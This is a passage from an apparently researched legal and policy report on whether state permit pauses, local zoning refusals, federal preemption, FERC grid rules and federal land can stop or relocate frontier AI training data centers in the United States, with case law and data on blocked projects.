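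Under the separation of powers, the legislature makes law and the governor carries it out. In *Rapp v. Carey* (1978), New York's highest court struck down an executive order that required thousands of state employees to disclose their finances, because the governor had made policy that the legislature had not authorized. In *Clark v. Cuomo* (1985), the same court upheld an order that had state agencies help people register to vote, because it furthered a policy the legislature had already adopted.

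Hochul's order has features of both cases. The legislature passed a moratorium by large majorities, so it would be hard to argue that she defied it. But a bill is not law until the governor signs it, and her order substituted a higher threshold, a different end date and its own exemptions. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the same court struck down statewide smoking rules partly because a health agency had made exceptions for economic reasons, which the court considered a compromise for elected legislators to make. A developer could make the same argument against Hochul's pause, which covers commercial data centers but exempts academic ones.

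New York can also cite its environmental review law to support the pause. That law generally forbids agencies to approve a project before the required study is done, and the pause lasts until a study under the law is finished. But the law is an imperfect basis for a statewide pause, because agencies normally review each project separately and don't have to stop all similar projects while they write a generic study.

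Oregon has no comparable review law, so Kotek's pause has less support. The state's constitution also allows only the legislature to suspend the operation of the laws. Umatilla can argue that telling DEQ to stop applying its permit statutes to one industry is a suspension. The state can reply that the statutes remain in force and that DEQ has only postponed some decisions. Kotek's reasons for the pause make that reply harder to sustain. Waiting for lawmakers to write new rules has no bearing on whether an application meets DEQ's current permit standards, which concern whether a project would pollute too much.

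New York's Uniform Procedures Act sets deadlines for the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC). DEC has 15 days, or 60 for some permits, to tell an applicant whether an application is complete. If it doesn't respond, the law treats the application as complete. DEC then has a deadline to decide on the permit, and if it misses that deadline, the applicant can in some cases get the permit by default.

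The order probably stops only incomplete applications because DEC has to decide soon after it finds an application complete, and a hold before that finding keeps the deadline for that decision from starting. A developer can still argue that an application with every required document is complete despite the order. DEC's best response may be to identify something missing, which it often can for a project of this size.

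The federal Clean Air Act also requires a decision on a major source's preconstruction permit within one year of a complete application. Oregon's pause lasts just under nine months, so DEQ could follow it for the full period and still meet that deadline for some applications. Even where there is no fixed deadline, Oregon courts can order an agency to act if it has unlawfully refused to decide or has unreasonably delayed.

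An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. New York's courts have defined a rule as a fixed, general principle that an agency applies without regard to the facts of each case. A hold on every data center of 50 megawatts or more seems to fit that description, and neither governor took public comments first.

However, New York's rulemaking statute does not apply to the governor, and Oregon's exempts the governor's executive orders. A challenger would therefore have to argue that the agency adopted its own rule when it applied the pause. Oregon is also more open to challenge here, because Kotek gave her October instruction in a letter to an agency director, and a court would have to decide whether the letter counts as an executive order.

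Umatilla's case looks stronger than a similar one against New York would be, although courts are often reluctant to manage an agency's workload. A victory might change little, because the judge would probably order DEQ to resume work, not to issue any permit, and the pause could expire before an appeal ends. If Oregon's legislature passes a moratorium after it convenes in January, the dispute over the governor's power will no longer matter for new projects.

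### Which sites can continue

Data centers that already have permits can keep operating under both pauses. Their owners can generally install newer chips too, as long as the work doesn't count as an expansion or need a new permit. The text of New York's order does not cover permit renewals for projects under construction, though Kosek and Lee advise developers to check whether DEC agrees.

A developer in New York could also try to design a campus that needs no discretionary state permit. It could choose old industrial land without wetlands, use dry cooling, and replace diesel generators with batteries, since a training run can resume after a power cut. The site would still need stormwater permit coverage during construction, so the plan might fail if DEC treats that coverage as discretionary. The same design would be less useful in Oregon, where the pause covers all air and water pollution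 permits.

A developer could also divide a campus into twenty-one sites of 49 megawatts each, which would stay under New York's threshold and together provide just over a gigawatt. But if the sites were adjacent, DEC could treat them as one project, and if they were far apart, the developer would need twenty-one local approvals and fast fiber links between them.

Most developers of frontier training facilities are building outside the two governors' states. The three largest American AI sites in late November were in Tennessee, Indiana and Texas, where neither governor's pause applies.

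## How far does federal law limit these refusals?

Federal law puts few limits on state and local refusals. The Constitution bars states and localities from favoring their own businesses over outsiders, but a county that turns away every large data center does not favor local ones. Congress has passed no law that overrides local decisions about where data centers go. Federal agencies, however, control access to the interstate transmission grid and the use of federal land, so they can help a developer in some places. A state ban on AI training would be easier to challenge in federal court than a refused permit, and Congress is more likely to override such a ban.

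### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long held that this power also limits what states can do when Congress has not acted, a doctrine known as the dormant Commerce Clause. The doctrine applies to counties and cities too.

A court will nearly always strike down a law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses or goods. To save it, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a legitimate local purpose and that no reasonable, nondiscriminatory alternative exists, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023). A county that accepted data centers only from companies based in its own state would probably fail this test.

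Laws that treat everyone alike face an easier test, set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). A court upholds such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state, which would have required the grower to build a $200,000 packing plant. The state mainly wanted the fruit to carry Arizona's name, and the Court found this benefit too small to justify the cost.

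In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court made the *Pike* test harder for challengers to use. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very tight confinement, wherever the pigs were raised. Pork producers conceded that the law treated in-state and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that it was almost automatically invalid because it controlled farming in other states. All nine justices rejected that argument.

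The producers also relied on *Pike*. Five justices thought they had adequately alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six accepted that courts can weigh such a burden against a law's benefits. But only four justices held both views, so the producers lost.

| Justices | Substantial burden alleged? | Can courts weigh it against the benefits? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back for weighing |
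| Barrett | Yes | Not in this case | Uphold the law |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | No | Yes | Uphold the law |
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the law |

The Congressional Research Service concluded that future challengers will have to allege discrimination before a court will weigh a law's burdens against its benefits. That reading may be too strict, since six justices were willing to hear at least some challenges to laws that do not discriminate. But the majority urged "extreme caution" before striking down a law that voters or their representatives have adopted.

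### A city limit and a state ban on training

In November 2026, voters in Trenton, Ohio, amended the city charter to prohibit data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. Prologis, a real estate company, was already developing a 250-megawatt data center there, reportedly for Amazon. Prologis sued the city in federal court on November 12, arguing that it had a vested right to finish the project, according to Giella (2026), in *New zoning laws threaten data center construction across US*.

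A Commerce Clause claim would be weaker, because Trenton's limit applies equally to an Ohio company and to Prologis, which is based in San Francisco. The claim would be no stronger if every company that wanted to build a large data center there came from another state. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred oil refiners from operating gas stations, even though Maryland had no refineries and the law therefore affected only out-of-state companies.

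Prologis would also struggle under *Pike*, because it can build elsewhere. In *Ross*, Justice Gorsuch wrote for four justices that a law does not substantially burden commerce merely because business may move from one set of producers to another. A data center also stays in one place, so it doesn't face conflicting local rules the way a train crossing several states faces different limits on its length.

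Developers could argue that many local refusals together create a national shortage of sites. This argument would be stronger if most places with spare electricity refused to host training facilities. Even then, a county could reply that it is responsible only for its own decision.

New York's pause on state permits is slightly more open to challenge because it exempts Empire AI, the state-backed research consortium. The Supreme Court held in *United Haulers Association v. Oneida-Herkimer Solid Waste Management Authority* (2007) that a law may favor a public body if it treats all private companies alike. Empire AI includes private universities, so the exemption does not fit that rule perfectly. But a commercial developer would probably also have to show that it competes with Empire AI, and few companies that train frontier models compete with a university computing center.

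Developers' lawyers seem to think other claims are stronger than those based on interstate commerce. Heatmap News' *Data Center Moratoria Are ‘Unconstitutional,’ Lawsuits Claim* (2026) describes federal suits against Nashville, Wixom in Michigan, and Urbana in Ohio. The constitutional arguments it reports are mainly about due process and equal treatment.

A state ban on training would be neutral too if it applied to every company. But it would impose a larger burden than a refused rezoning, because it would cover a whole state and could force owners to stop using chips already installed. Its local benefits would also be harder to show. When a county refuses a data center because of noise or a falling water table, its own residents benefit. If a very capable model could cause harm anywhere, a state gains little safety by making a company train it in another state.

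The state might avoid that problem by banning the use or sale of such models within its borders, wherever companies trained them. *Ross* would help the state, since California's pork law worked the same way. But the five justices who saw a substantial burden in the pork case might see a larger one here, because a company cannot easily train a separate frontier model for one state.

A training ban would probably also face a free speech claim. Federal appeals courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, although it is unclear whether that protection covers training a model. Land-use rules are easier to defend against such a claim. In *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that kept adult cinemas away from homes, churches and schools, because the city was mainly concerned with effects such as crime and falling property values, not with the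 films. A city that limits data centers because of their noise could make the same argument if free speech law applied.

### When motive matters

Under the Commerce Clause, courts mainly ask whether officials wanted to protect local businesses from outside competition. Other motives can matter in preemption cases, where a company argues that federal law has displaced a state or local rule. Congress can displace such a rule expressly, and courts can also infer preemption when the rule conflicts with a federal statute or enters a field Congress has reserved for federal regulators.

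Nuclear power is the best-known example of a field that Congress has partly reserved for federal regulation. Federal regulators control radiation safety, while states decide whether they need a power plant and whether it makes economic sense. In 1976 California halted new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a way to dispose of high-level waste. Two utilities argued that the halt was really a safety rule, which only federal regulators could impose.

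The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the halt in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). The justices accepted the state's economic explanation that a plant with nowhere to send its waste might have to close early and leave customers with the cost. They declined to search for a hidden motive, and noted that a state determined to stop nuclear power could do so anyway by refusing on economic grounds to issue the certificate each plant needed.

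That last point supports using ordinary permits against an industry that a state could not regulate directly. However, California had given economic reasons for its law, and it might well have lost if its legislature had cited radiation safety instead.

The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the question of motive in *Virginia Uranium, Inc. v. Warren* (2019). Virginia bans uranium mining. A company that wanted to mine a deposit at Coles Hill argued that the state's real concern was radiation from processing the ore and storing the waste, which federal regulators control. Six justices ruled for Virginia, but for different reasons.

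Justice Gorsuch, joined by Justices Thomas and Kavanaugh, wrote that courts should generally look at what a state did, not why it did it. Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, thought that discussion went further than the case required. They upheld Virginia's ban on the narrower ground that federal law does not regulate uranium mining on private land. The three dissenters would have used evidence of the state's purpose to strike down the ban, according to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Opinion Analysis* (2019).

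SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* concluded that the role of motive remained unsettled. Justices Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court. The three justices who most opposed probing motive still serve, as do two of the dissenters. A new case would therefore probably depend on Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Barrett and Jackson.

### Nerve agents in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, once went further than refusing a permit and banned a kind of research. In the fall of 1983, the consulting firm Arthur D. Little began testing small quantities of chemical warfare agents for the Defense Department at its laboratory there. The laboratory met all federal and state standards, but it was within several hundred feet of homes and a busy commercial area.

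In March 1984 the city's health commissioner prohibited anyone from testing, storing, transporting or disposing of five of these agents in Cambridge until experts had studied the danger. A scientific committee later called the risks unacceptable in such a densely populated city, and the commissioner reaffirmed the ban. The firm argued that the Constitution leaves national defense to the federal government.

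The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the ban in *Arthur D. Little, Inc. v. Commissioner of Health and Hospitals of Cambridge* (1985). The court found nothing to suggest that the ban would have more than a "speculative and indirect" effect on national defense. It also held that the firm's contract with the Defense Department did not override the city's rule. The firm's research had prompted the ban, and no one else in the city was doing such work, but this did not matter because the rule applied to everyone.

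This is a useful precedent for a city that wants to ban AI training in an existing building, though courts outside Massachusetts do not have to follow it. An AI ban may also be harder to defend as a local health rule. The nerve agent ban plainly was one, because a leak would kill people near the laboratory, while the harm from a dangerous AI model could occur anywhere. A large AI site may also matter more to national defense than one firm's tests. The Defense Department has already told a federal court that xAI's data center in the Memphis area is critical to national security.

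### If officials say they want to stop AI

Suppose a county commissioner says at a public hearing that nobody should build more powerful AI, and then votes against a rezoning for that reason. The remark would do little to help the developer under the Commerce Clause, because the commissioner wants to stop the activity everywhere, not protect local companies from competition. The developer would have a stronger claim if the commissioner wanted to save the county's electricity for an AI company based in the state.

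The remark would not help much with preemption either. No federal statute reserves AI safety for a federal agency, so the county has not entered an exclusively federal field. The president's policy of building data centers quickly is not enough to displace a zoning decision. In the Cambridge case, the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court required "hard evidence of conflict" with federal law, and in *Virginia Uranium*, Justice Gorsuch looked for preemption in a statute's text and structure.

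State law would be more of a problem for the county, because a judge could decide that the state did not grant zoning power for slowing AI development. The developer could use the commissioner's frank remarks to argue this, but if other commissioners cited traffic, noise or farmland, the judge would probably uphold the refusal as "fairly debatable".

Courts are more likely to overturn a refusal when the official has less discretion. If an air agency or a utility commission refused a project because its computers might train a dangerous model, a court would probably reverse the decision without having to decide any question of federal law.

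Ballot measures make motive much harder to prove. About 80 percent of Trenton's voters supported the charter amendment, and a court cannot question them all about their reasons. Giella reports that Ballotpedia, an online election guide, counted 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, 2026, and that voters favored limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped them. Some voters may have worried about AI itself and others about their electricity bills, but the legal effect is the same.

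A training ban would name AI as its target, so its sponsors would have to defend that purpose openly. Naming AI does not make the ban unlawful today. But if Congress ever reserved AI safety for federal regulators, the ban would be an obvious candidate for preemption, while a court might have to examine hearing transcripts to decide whether a zoning refusal had the same aim.

### FERC's authority over the grid

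Under the Federal Power Act, FERC regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales. States regulate retail sales, local distribution and the siting of power plants, and have traditionally overseen how large customers connect. This division is less clear for a data center that needs a gigawatt, because it may connect directly to the interstate transmission system or share a site with a power plant that sells to the wholesale market.

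In October 2025 the Energy Department asked FERC to consider asserting authority over how customers with loads of more than 20 megawatts connect to the interstate transmission system. State regulators objected. FERC has so far chosen a narrower approach, regulating the transmission service that these customers use and leaving the rest to the states.

FERC's first major order under this approach, in December 2025, concerned data centers beside power plants in the territory of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. FERC held that a power plant's connection to the transmission system remains under federal authority even if the plant also supplies a data center on its own side of the connection. It also told PJM to offer these customers a new service, called contract demand, that lets them reserve less grid capacity than their full demand.

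Suppose a 1,000-megawatt campus stands beside an 800-megawatt plant. Under a conventional arrangement, the campus might have to reserve all 1,000 megawatts from the grid in case the plant failed. With contract demand, it could reserve only 200, and the grid operator would need to build fewer new lines. If the plant failed, the campus would have to cut its use to 200 megawatts immediately, and it would need equipment to enforce that limit. A company that trains models can accept such a cut more easily than a hospital could.

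On June 18, 2026, FERC issued orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates, including PJM. The six together serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity demand. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026) explains that each order required an operator to justify its rules for large customers or propose better ones. FERC defined a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer of at least 50 megawatts that connects above 69 kilovolts, which excludes most smaller data centers.

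The orders could save developers time. FERC said that studying a new large customer should take no more than 60 to 90 days, while some operators now take about nine months, according to White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules*. FERC also wants operators to offer temporary service while they finish new lines, and to study a data center together with the power plant that will supply it.

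In return, customers would bear more of the risk. They or their utilities would sign agreements to pay at least a minimum share of the cost of new lines, backed by financial security. FERC also said it was unfair for large customers to avoid transmission charges by subtracting the power they generate on site from the power they use. A campus with its own power plant may therefore save less on its grid connection than its developer expected.

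None of this, including a faster study, lets a developer build where a county has refused or the zoning doesn't allow the project. FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, said the orders do not interfere with the states' authority over power plant choices, the location of connections or retail sales. Wilson and Li add that states also keep control over where large projects go and how developers build them.

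FERC could try to go further. One commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would "not hesitate" to use more of its authority over transmission if states did not act quickly. But even if it took over regulation of every large customer's grid connection, it would have no power to rezone farmland or issue an air permit.

The orders also do not cover some of the largest AI sites. Only one of the top three in Epoch AI's late-November ranking, Amazon and Anthropic's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is in the territory of one of the six operators. The Memphis site is in the Tennessee Valley Authority's region, which has no such operator. The Abilene site is on the main Texas grid, which is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction.

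Most of the follow-up now depends on the operators. FERC reconsidered its PJM order in 2026, and a separate proceeding will settle PJM's detailed rules. The six operators had until August 17 to answer the June orders but could ask for a delay of up to 90 days. New York's operator expected to propose rules for large customers by December 2026, but did not expect to propose rules for data centers beside power plants until 2027. FERC has kept the Energy Department's original proposal open, so it could still write national rules.

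### Federal land near Boulder City

A developer can avoid local zoning by building on federal land. The Constitution gives Congress power over federal property, and local governments generally cannot impose their land-use plans on it. The Supreme Court held in *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987) that a state can still apply environmental rules to a private company working there. A data center on federal land may therefore need state air and water permits, and a statewide pause on those permits could stop it.

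The federal government has encouraged this route. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, directed agencies to speed up their own permits and make federal sites available. The Energy Department then chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for possible AI data centers.

The first data center to win approval on public land is near Boulder City, Nevada. Its developer, Townsite Solar 2, originally wanted to build it on city-owned land. In May 2026 the city's planning commission voted against the project after more than three hours of public opposition, according to KTNV's *Boulder City planning commission rejects AI data center proposal*.

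The federal government owned a parcel next to the city's land. In 2023, the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which manages most federal land in Nevada, had allowed the same developer to build a solar plant there. In June 2026, it changed that permission to allow a data center on 88.5 acres. The BLM's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* cites Trump's executive order. The developer then withdrew its application to the city, as Solis (2026) reported in *Developer withdraws Boulder City data center, signals move to federal land*.

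BLM had used a checklist, rather than a new environmental assessment, to conclude that the data center was "substantially the same" as the solar plant it had studied in 2023. The city appealed to the Interior Board of Land Appeals, a panel of administrative judges in BLM's own department. The Sierra Club and the Center for Biological Diversity filed a separate appeal.

On September 1 the board halted the project while it considers the appeals. The data center would have four buildings totaling 300,000 square feet and would draw power from the grid, while a solar plant would supply power to the grid, according to The Nevada Independent's *Judge orders pause on Boulder City data center* (2026). BLM had described both construction periods as "12 to 18 months", although the solar plant would have taken 12 months and the data center 18. The board found that using the same range for both hid a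 50 percent increase in the effects of construction.

The judge, David Gunter, accepted that AI infrastructure is important to the country, but found that neither BLM nor the developer had shown that delaying this data center would be a major setback for that infrastructure. The data center would draw 167 megawatts, about an eighth of what the computing hardware at Colossus 2 uses. BLM might have a better argument for a campus that was clearly going to train a leading model.

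The board's order does not bar data centers from public land. Beatty Wozniak's *Federal Government Stays First Data Center Project on Federal Lands* (2026) notes that the board objected to the shortcut in the environmental review, not to the project. BLM can study the data center properly and approve it again. The firm advises developers to allow 12 to 24 months for such an appeal, at least as long as most county moratoria last.

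The Boulder City Review reports that the developer says it will carry out a comprehensive environmental review and continue with the project. KGTV's *First-ever data center proposed on US public land tests oversight rules* (2026) reported that the project still faced legal and environmental scrutiny in early December. BLM is considering other data centers on public land in Nevada, according to Sierra Club's *Appeal Halts Public Lands Data Center in Nevada Before Construction Begins* (2026).

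Federal land is most useful to developers in the West. The federal government manages about 80 percent of Nevada (Solis, 2026, *Federal judge halts data center construction on public land*) but very little of most eastern states. Much of the western land is far from large power lines and in areas where water is scarce. A city next to a suitable site cannot veto a project there, but it can delay one through a federal appeal, as Boulder City has done.

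### What a president can do alone

Trump has criticized state refusals, but he does not appear to have issued an order overriding one. The day after Governor Hochul paused New York's permits in July 2026, he demanded that she reverse the decision immediately. She refused within hours, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump calls New York’s data centre pause a ‘terrible decision’*.

The president has little legal power to force New York to issue permits. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program, and the president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution to displace state law. The Justice Department can join lawsuits, as it tried to do in the xAI case, but a judge decides them.

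Trump's executive order of December 2025 on state AI laws treats zoning and AI regulation differently. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unlawfully regulate interstate commerce. It also called for a federal statute that would preempt many of those laws, but not state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The task force would therefore be more likely to challenge a state ban on training than a county's refusal to rezone farmland.

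The administration has also given states a reason to refuse some projects. North Carolina's regulators cited the administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge when they rejected Duke's gas plant. In July 2026, Trump was expected to announce that 23 governors had signed the pledge (Rowe, 2026, *WATCH LIVE*).

### Bills to protect local control

Members of Congress from both parties have proposed federal limits on data centers. In June, Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* reported that more than a dozen bills to investigate or restrict data centers had appeared in three months of 2026. Several would protect households from higher electricity costs, and one, from Senator Bernie Sanders, would stop construction of new data centers nationwide until Congress passes AI safeguards.

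Republicans have introduced two House bills that deal directly with local control. Representative Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania introduced one of them, the *Local Control Protection Act* (H.R. 9262), on June 11, 2026. It would restrict companies' ability to sue municipalities that reject data centers. Developers would also have to file a legally binding community benefits agreement or lose federal tax incentives, according to Axios.

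Limits on lawsuits could matter a lot to small governments. Hill County repealed its moratorium within weeks of a $100 million suit, and a county that did not fear such a claim could hold out longer. But Congress would have more difficulty blocking every kind of case. Saline Township's developer relied on a Michigan statute in a Michigan court, and some claims for compensation come directly from the Constitution.

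The other bill, Michigan Representative Tom Barrett's *Protecting Local Control of Data Centers Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would forbid the head of a federal agency from overriding state or local authority over land use and permits for data centers on non-federal land. It would also bar agencies from requiring state or local governments to give up that authority in exchange for federal data center funds.

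Barrett's bill would change little at first, because no federal agency claims a general power to overrule local zoning for data centers. It would mainly prevent an agency from claiming one later or from using federal money to achieve the same result. The bill would not have helped Boulder City, whose dispute is about federal land. It also would not stop a state from overriding its own counties, as West Virginia has done.

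### What Congress could override

Congress could override local refusals because building data centers is interstate commerce. It would have to regulate private developers rather than order states to act, since direct commands to states can violate the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service made the same distinction in discussing a possible federal law on pork.

The Natural Gas Act is one model. A company with a federal certificate for an interstate pipeline can build it despite local zoning and can take the land it needs through eminent domain. A similar law for data centers would remove most of the power counties now have over them. Congress would also have to decide which projects deserve a federal certificate, and a new or existing agency would have to judge hundreds of sites.

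The Telecommunications Act of 1996 takes a milder approach to cell towers. Local governments keep their zoning power, but they must decide within a reasonable time and give written reasons supported by evidence. They cannot ban wireless service altogether, and they cannot reject a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio waves if those emissions meet federal limits.

A similar law for data centers could let counties consider noise, water and farmland but forbid them to consider the dangers of AI. Officials' motives would matter much more than they do now. A developer could use a commissioner's remark about stopping AI as evidence that the county acted for a forbidden reason, and other officials would soon learn to mention only permitted reasons.

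The main attempts at preemption so far have concerned laws about AI itself. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI regulations for ten years, but the Senate removed that provision by 99 votes to 1. A state ban on training would have been central to the dispute, but an ordinary zoning rule would probably have remained enforceable because it regulates a building.

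The new Congress convenes in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both houses. Bresnahan's and Barrett's bills will expire if they have not passed by then, and members would have to reintroduce them. In June Axios judged that any of the data center bills had only a slim chance of passing. The November elections may have improved the odds, but Trump can veto whatever Congress passes.

Congress still looks unlikely to override local zoning. Opposition to data centers is strong in both parties, and Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, temporarily froze data center development in August 2026, according to Heatmap News. Members of either party would be voting to take power from their own towns soon after local voters had asked for stricter limits almost everywhere they had the chance.

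A broad federal AI law is more plausible, and its preemption clause could affect permits by accident. If the clause displaced state and local laws "regulating AI development", for example, a developer could argue that a ban on large data centers is such a law. A county could answer that it regulates buildings of a certain size, regardless of what their computers do. Congress could prevent years of lawsuits over that question by stating whether the clause covers zoning, electricity and environmental permits.

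## Have these tools stopped frontier training, or only moved it?

Local refusals have stopped dozens of data centers, but there is no clear case of a refusal stopping a company from training a frontier model. The three largest AI sites in the country are running, and developers are building larger ones. A company needs only one suitable site for its next big training run, so opponents would have to block it almost everywhere to prevent the run. Refusals still delay developers and cost them money, and they could limit the industry's total computing capacity if sites with electricity become scarcer than chips.

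### A study of 603 restrictions and 2,191 projects

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, matching 603 local restrictions with 2,191 proposed data center projects. The restrictions, 534 of them adopted in 2026, cover 445 counties and come from an updated version of Bommarito's moratorium dataset. In April that dataset held only 222 moratoria for all industries, but part of the increase since then reflects a more systematic search between May and July.

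Miklian took the projects from public inventories and federal air permit records, and merged entries that described the same campus. For 898 projects, the records gave both the county and the month of the announcement. For 110 of these, a government in the county adopted a restriction in the month of the announcement or the five months after it. The study compared how many of those 110 projects and how many of the other 788 had started construction by October 2026.

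Construction had started on 18 of the 110 projects that faced an early restriction (16 percent), compared with 370 of the other 788 (47 percent). But developers announced 86 of the 110 in 2026, so those projects had at most ten months to break ground. After adjusting for announcement month and project size, Miklian found that projects facing an early restriction were 7.9 percentage points less likely to have started, about a quarter of the unadjusted gap. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 16.8 points less likely to 2.0 points more likely, so early restrictions may have had no effect.

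The evidence for the six-month window is stronger on when local governments act than on whether acting early works better. Among counties with a dated first announcement, 33 adopted their first restriction within six months of it and nine in the following six months. The study's main comparison doesn't test its conclusion that early restrictions work better than late ones, because it compares projects with early restrictions to all other projects, including many in counties that never restricted anything.

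Miklian expected early restrictions to work best where residents had already organized, but found the opposite. Construction had started on 17 of 71 projects in counties with recorded opposition before the restriction, but on only one of 39 in counties without it. After the same adjustments, projects in counties without recorded prior opposition were 20.2 percentage points less likely to have started than projects without an early restriction. Where prior opposition had been recorded, they were only 1.4 points less likely.

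One explanation is that a permit application gives residents something to organize against, but a moratorium on new applications often comes too late to cover the project that prompted it. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for large data centers for 180 days in March 2026 but exempted two projects already in permitting. Missing data could also explain some of the difference, because both protests and groundbreakings may go unrecorded in counties with little news coverage.

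The study has other weaknesses, most of which Miklian points out. It matches projects and restrictions by county, although a city's moratorium doesn't apply outside the city. It also counts a project in Independence, Missouri, as restricted even though the city's pause exempts it. Some of the projects were failing anyway. Developers had canceled 24 of the 110 by October, but ten of those cancellations came before the restriction, six came in the same month, and only eight came after it.

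For frontier training, the study's biggest gap is that it doesn't track where developers go next. When a project fails to start in one county, the study can't show whether the same company built it in another. It also found that 256 of the 445 counties with restrictions had no recorded data center project. The restrictions in those 256 counties reduce the number of places a developer can consider, but they haven't yet stopped any known proposal.

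### How much of the blocked investment was real?

News reports usually cite much larger numbers. Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the AI research firm 10a Labs, counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March 2026 (*Q1 2026*, 2026). For the next three months, it counted 45 such projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects it began tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

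An earlier report, Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers roughly the two years to March 2025 and defines "delayed" broadly. A project is delayed if something has disrupted its original timetable but the developer is still seeking approval. Only $18 billion of the $64 billion was blocked. The delayed projects included a $3 billion data center in Powhatan County, Virginia, that the county had approved five months earlier.

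A blocked project can also come back somewhere else. Of the $18 billion, $14 billion was one project near Phoenix that the developer Tract withdrew in May 2024 because residents opposed the rezoning. Three months later, Tract announced a similar project nearby, with the mayor's support. Data Center Watch treats the new proposal as a separate project, so the old one still counts toward the blocked total, which would otherwise be about $4 billion.

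Listing a project as delayed can also understate its setbacks. The largest project on the delayed list was the $24.7 billion Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia. In March 2026 the state's Court of Appeals upheld the ruling that had voided its rezonings, and both developers have since given up, according to the University of Florida.

Speculative projects inflate the totals further, because a developer can announce a $5 billion campus before it has a tenant, a loan or a promise of electricity. Suppose three developers announce such campuses to attract the same tenant, and counties refuse two of them. A tracker could record $10 billion of blocked investment, although the tenant wanted only one campus and still gets it. GlobeSt (2026) describes "phantom data centers," whose developers have requested electricity without firm plans to build. When AEP Ohio's new tariff required developers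 to request a formal study, data center demand in the utility's queue fell by more than half.

Many projects would be late even if nobody opposed them. The research firm Sightline Climate found that 26 percent of the 110 projects due worldwide in 2025 missed their dates, according to Latitude Media (2026). Developers planned at least 16 gigawatts for 2026, but early in the year only 5 gigawatts were under construction. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) attributes the delays partly to shortages of power and grid equipment. Data Center Watch itself warns that blaming delays on opposition alone "oversimplifies a complex landscape".

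Counts of canceled projects are smaller but more informative. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) cites Heatmap's finding that local opposition led developers to cancel 25 projects in 2025, up from six in 2024. The 25 projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts in total, or about 190 megawatts each on average, well short of a frontier training facility.

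More recent cancellations may involve larger projects. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren 2026, Planetizen) reports that another tracker, Relae, counted 16 projects stopped in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier. Local governments formally denied seven and banned four through zoning, and developers withdrew the other five. The 16 projects were worth $64 billion, an average of $4 billion each, compared with $1.7 billion for Data Center Watch's 75 projects, though the two trackers use different methods.

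Even the large totals are small compared with the industry's spending. In *Communities are blocking billions in data centers*, Lichtenberg (2026) estimates that blocked projects equal 8 to 20 percent of one year's capital spending by the largest cloud companies. In May the rating agency Moody's expected six of these companies to spend $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027. Lichtenberg's percentages probably overstate the opponents' effect, because developers would have spread the cost of the blocked projects over several years.

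Moody's thought a chip shortage was limiting the industry more in the near term than local opposition was. If that is right, most refusals move computing capacity without reducing the country's total, because a company that loses one site installs its scarce chips at another. Refusals would start to reduce the total once companies had more chips than places to install them.

### Seven very large projects

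The table lists seven projects that are big enough for frontier training and whose permissions somebody contested.

| Site | Operator | Planned size | Permission contested | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 MW, already running | Air permits for gas turbines | Running; lawsuit continues |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | Up to 5,000 MW | Three new gas plants | Regulators approved the plants; campus under construction |
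| Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 MW by 2028 | Terms of the power contract | Microsoft signed; campus under construction |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage, for Oracle and OpenAI | 1,300 MW in the first phase | Collateral and transmission lines | Under construction; power may arrive late |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, for Oracle and OpenAI | 1,383 MW | Rezoning and power contracts | Township settled; construction began; appeal over contracts pending |
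| Hill County, Texas | RCM Hill | 1,235 MW | County moratorium | County rescinded it after a lawsuit |
| Digital Gateway, Virginia | QTS and Compass | $24.7 billion | Rezoning | Courts voided the rezonings; developers gave up |

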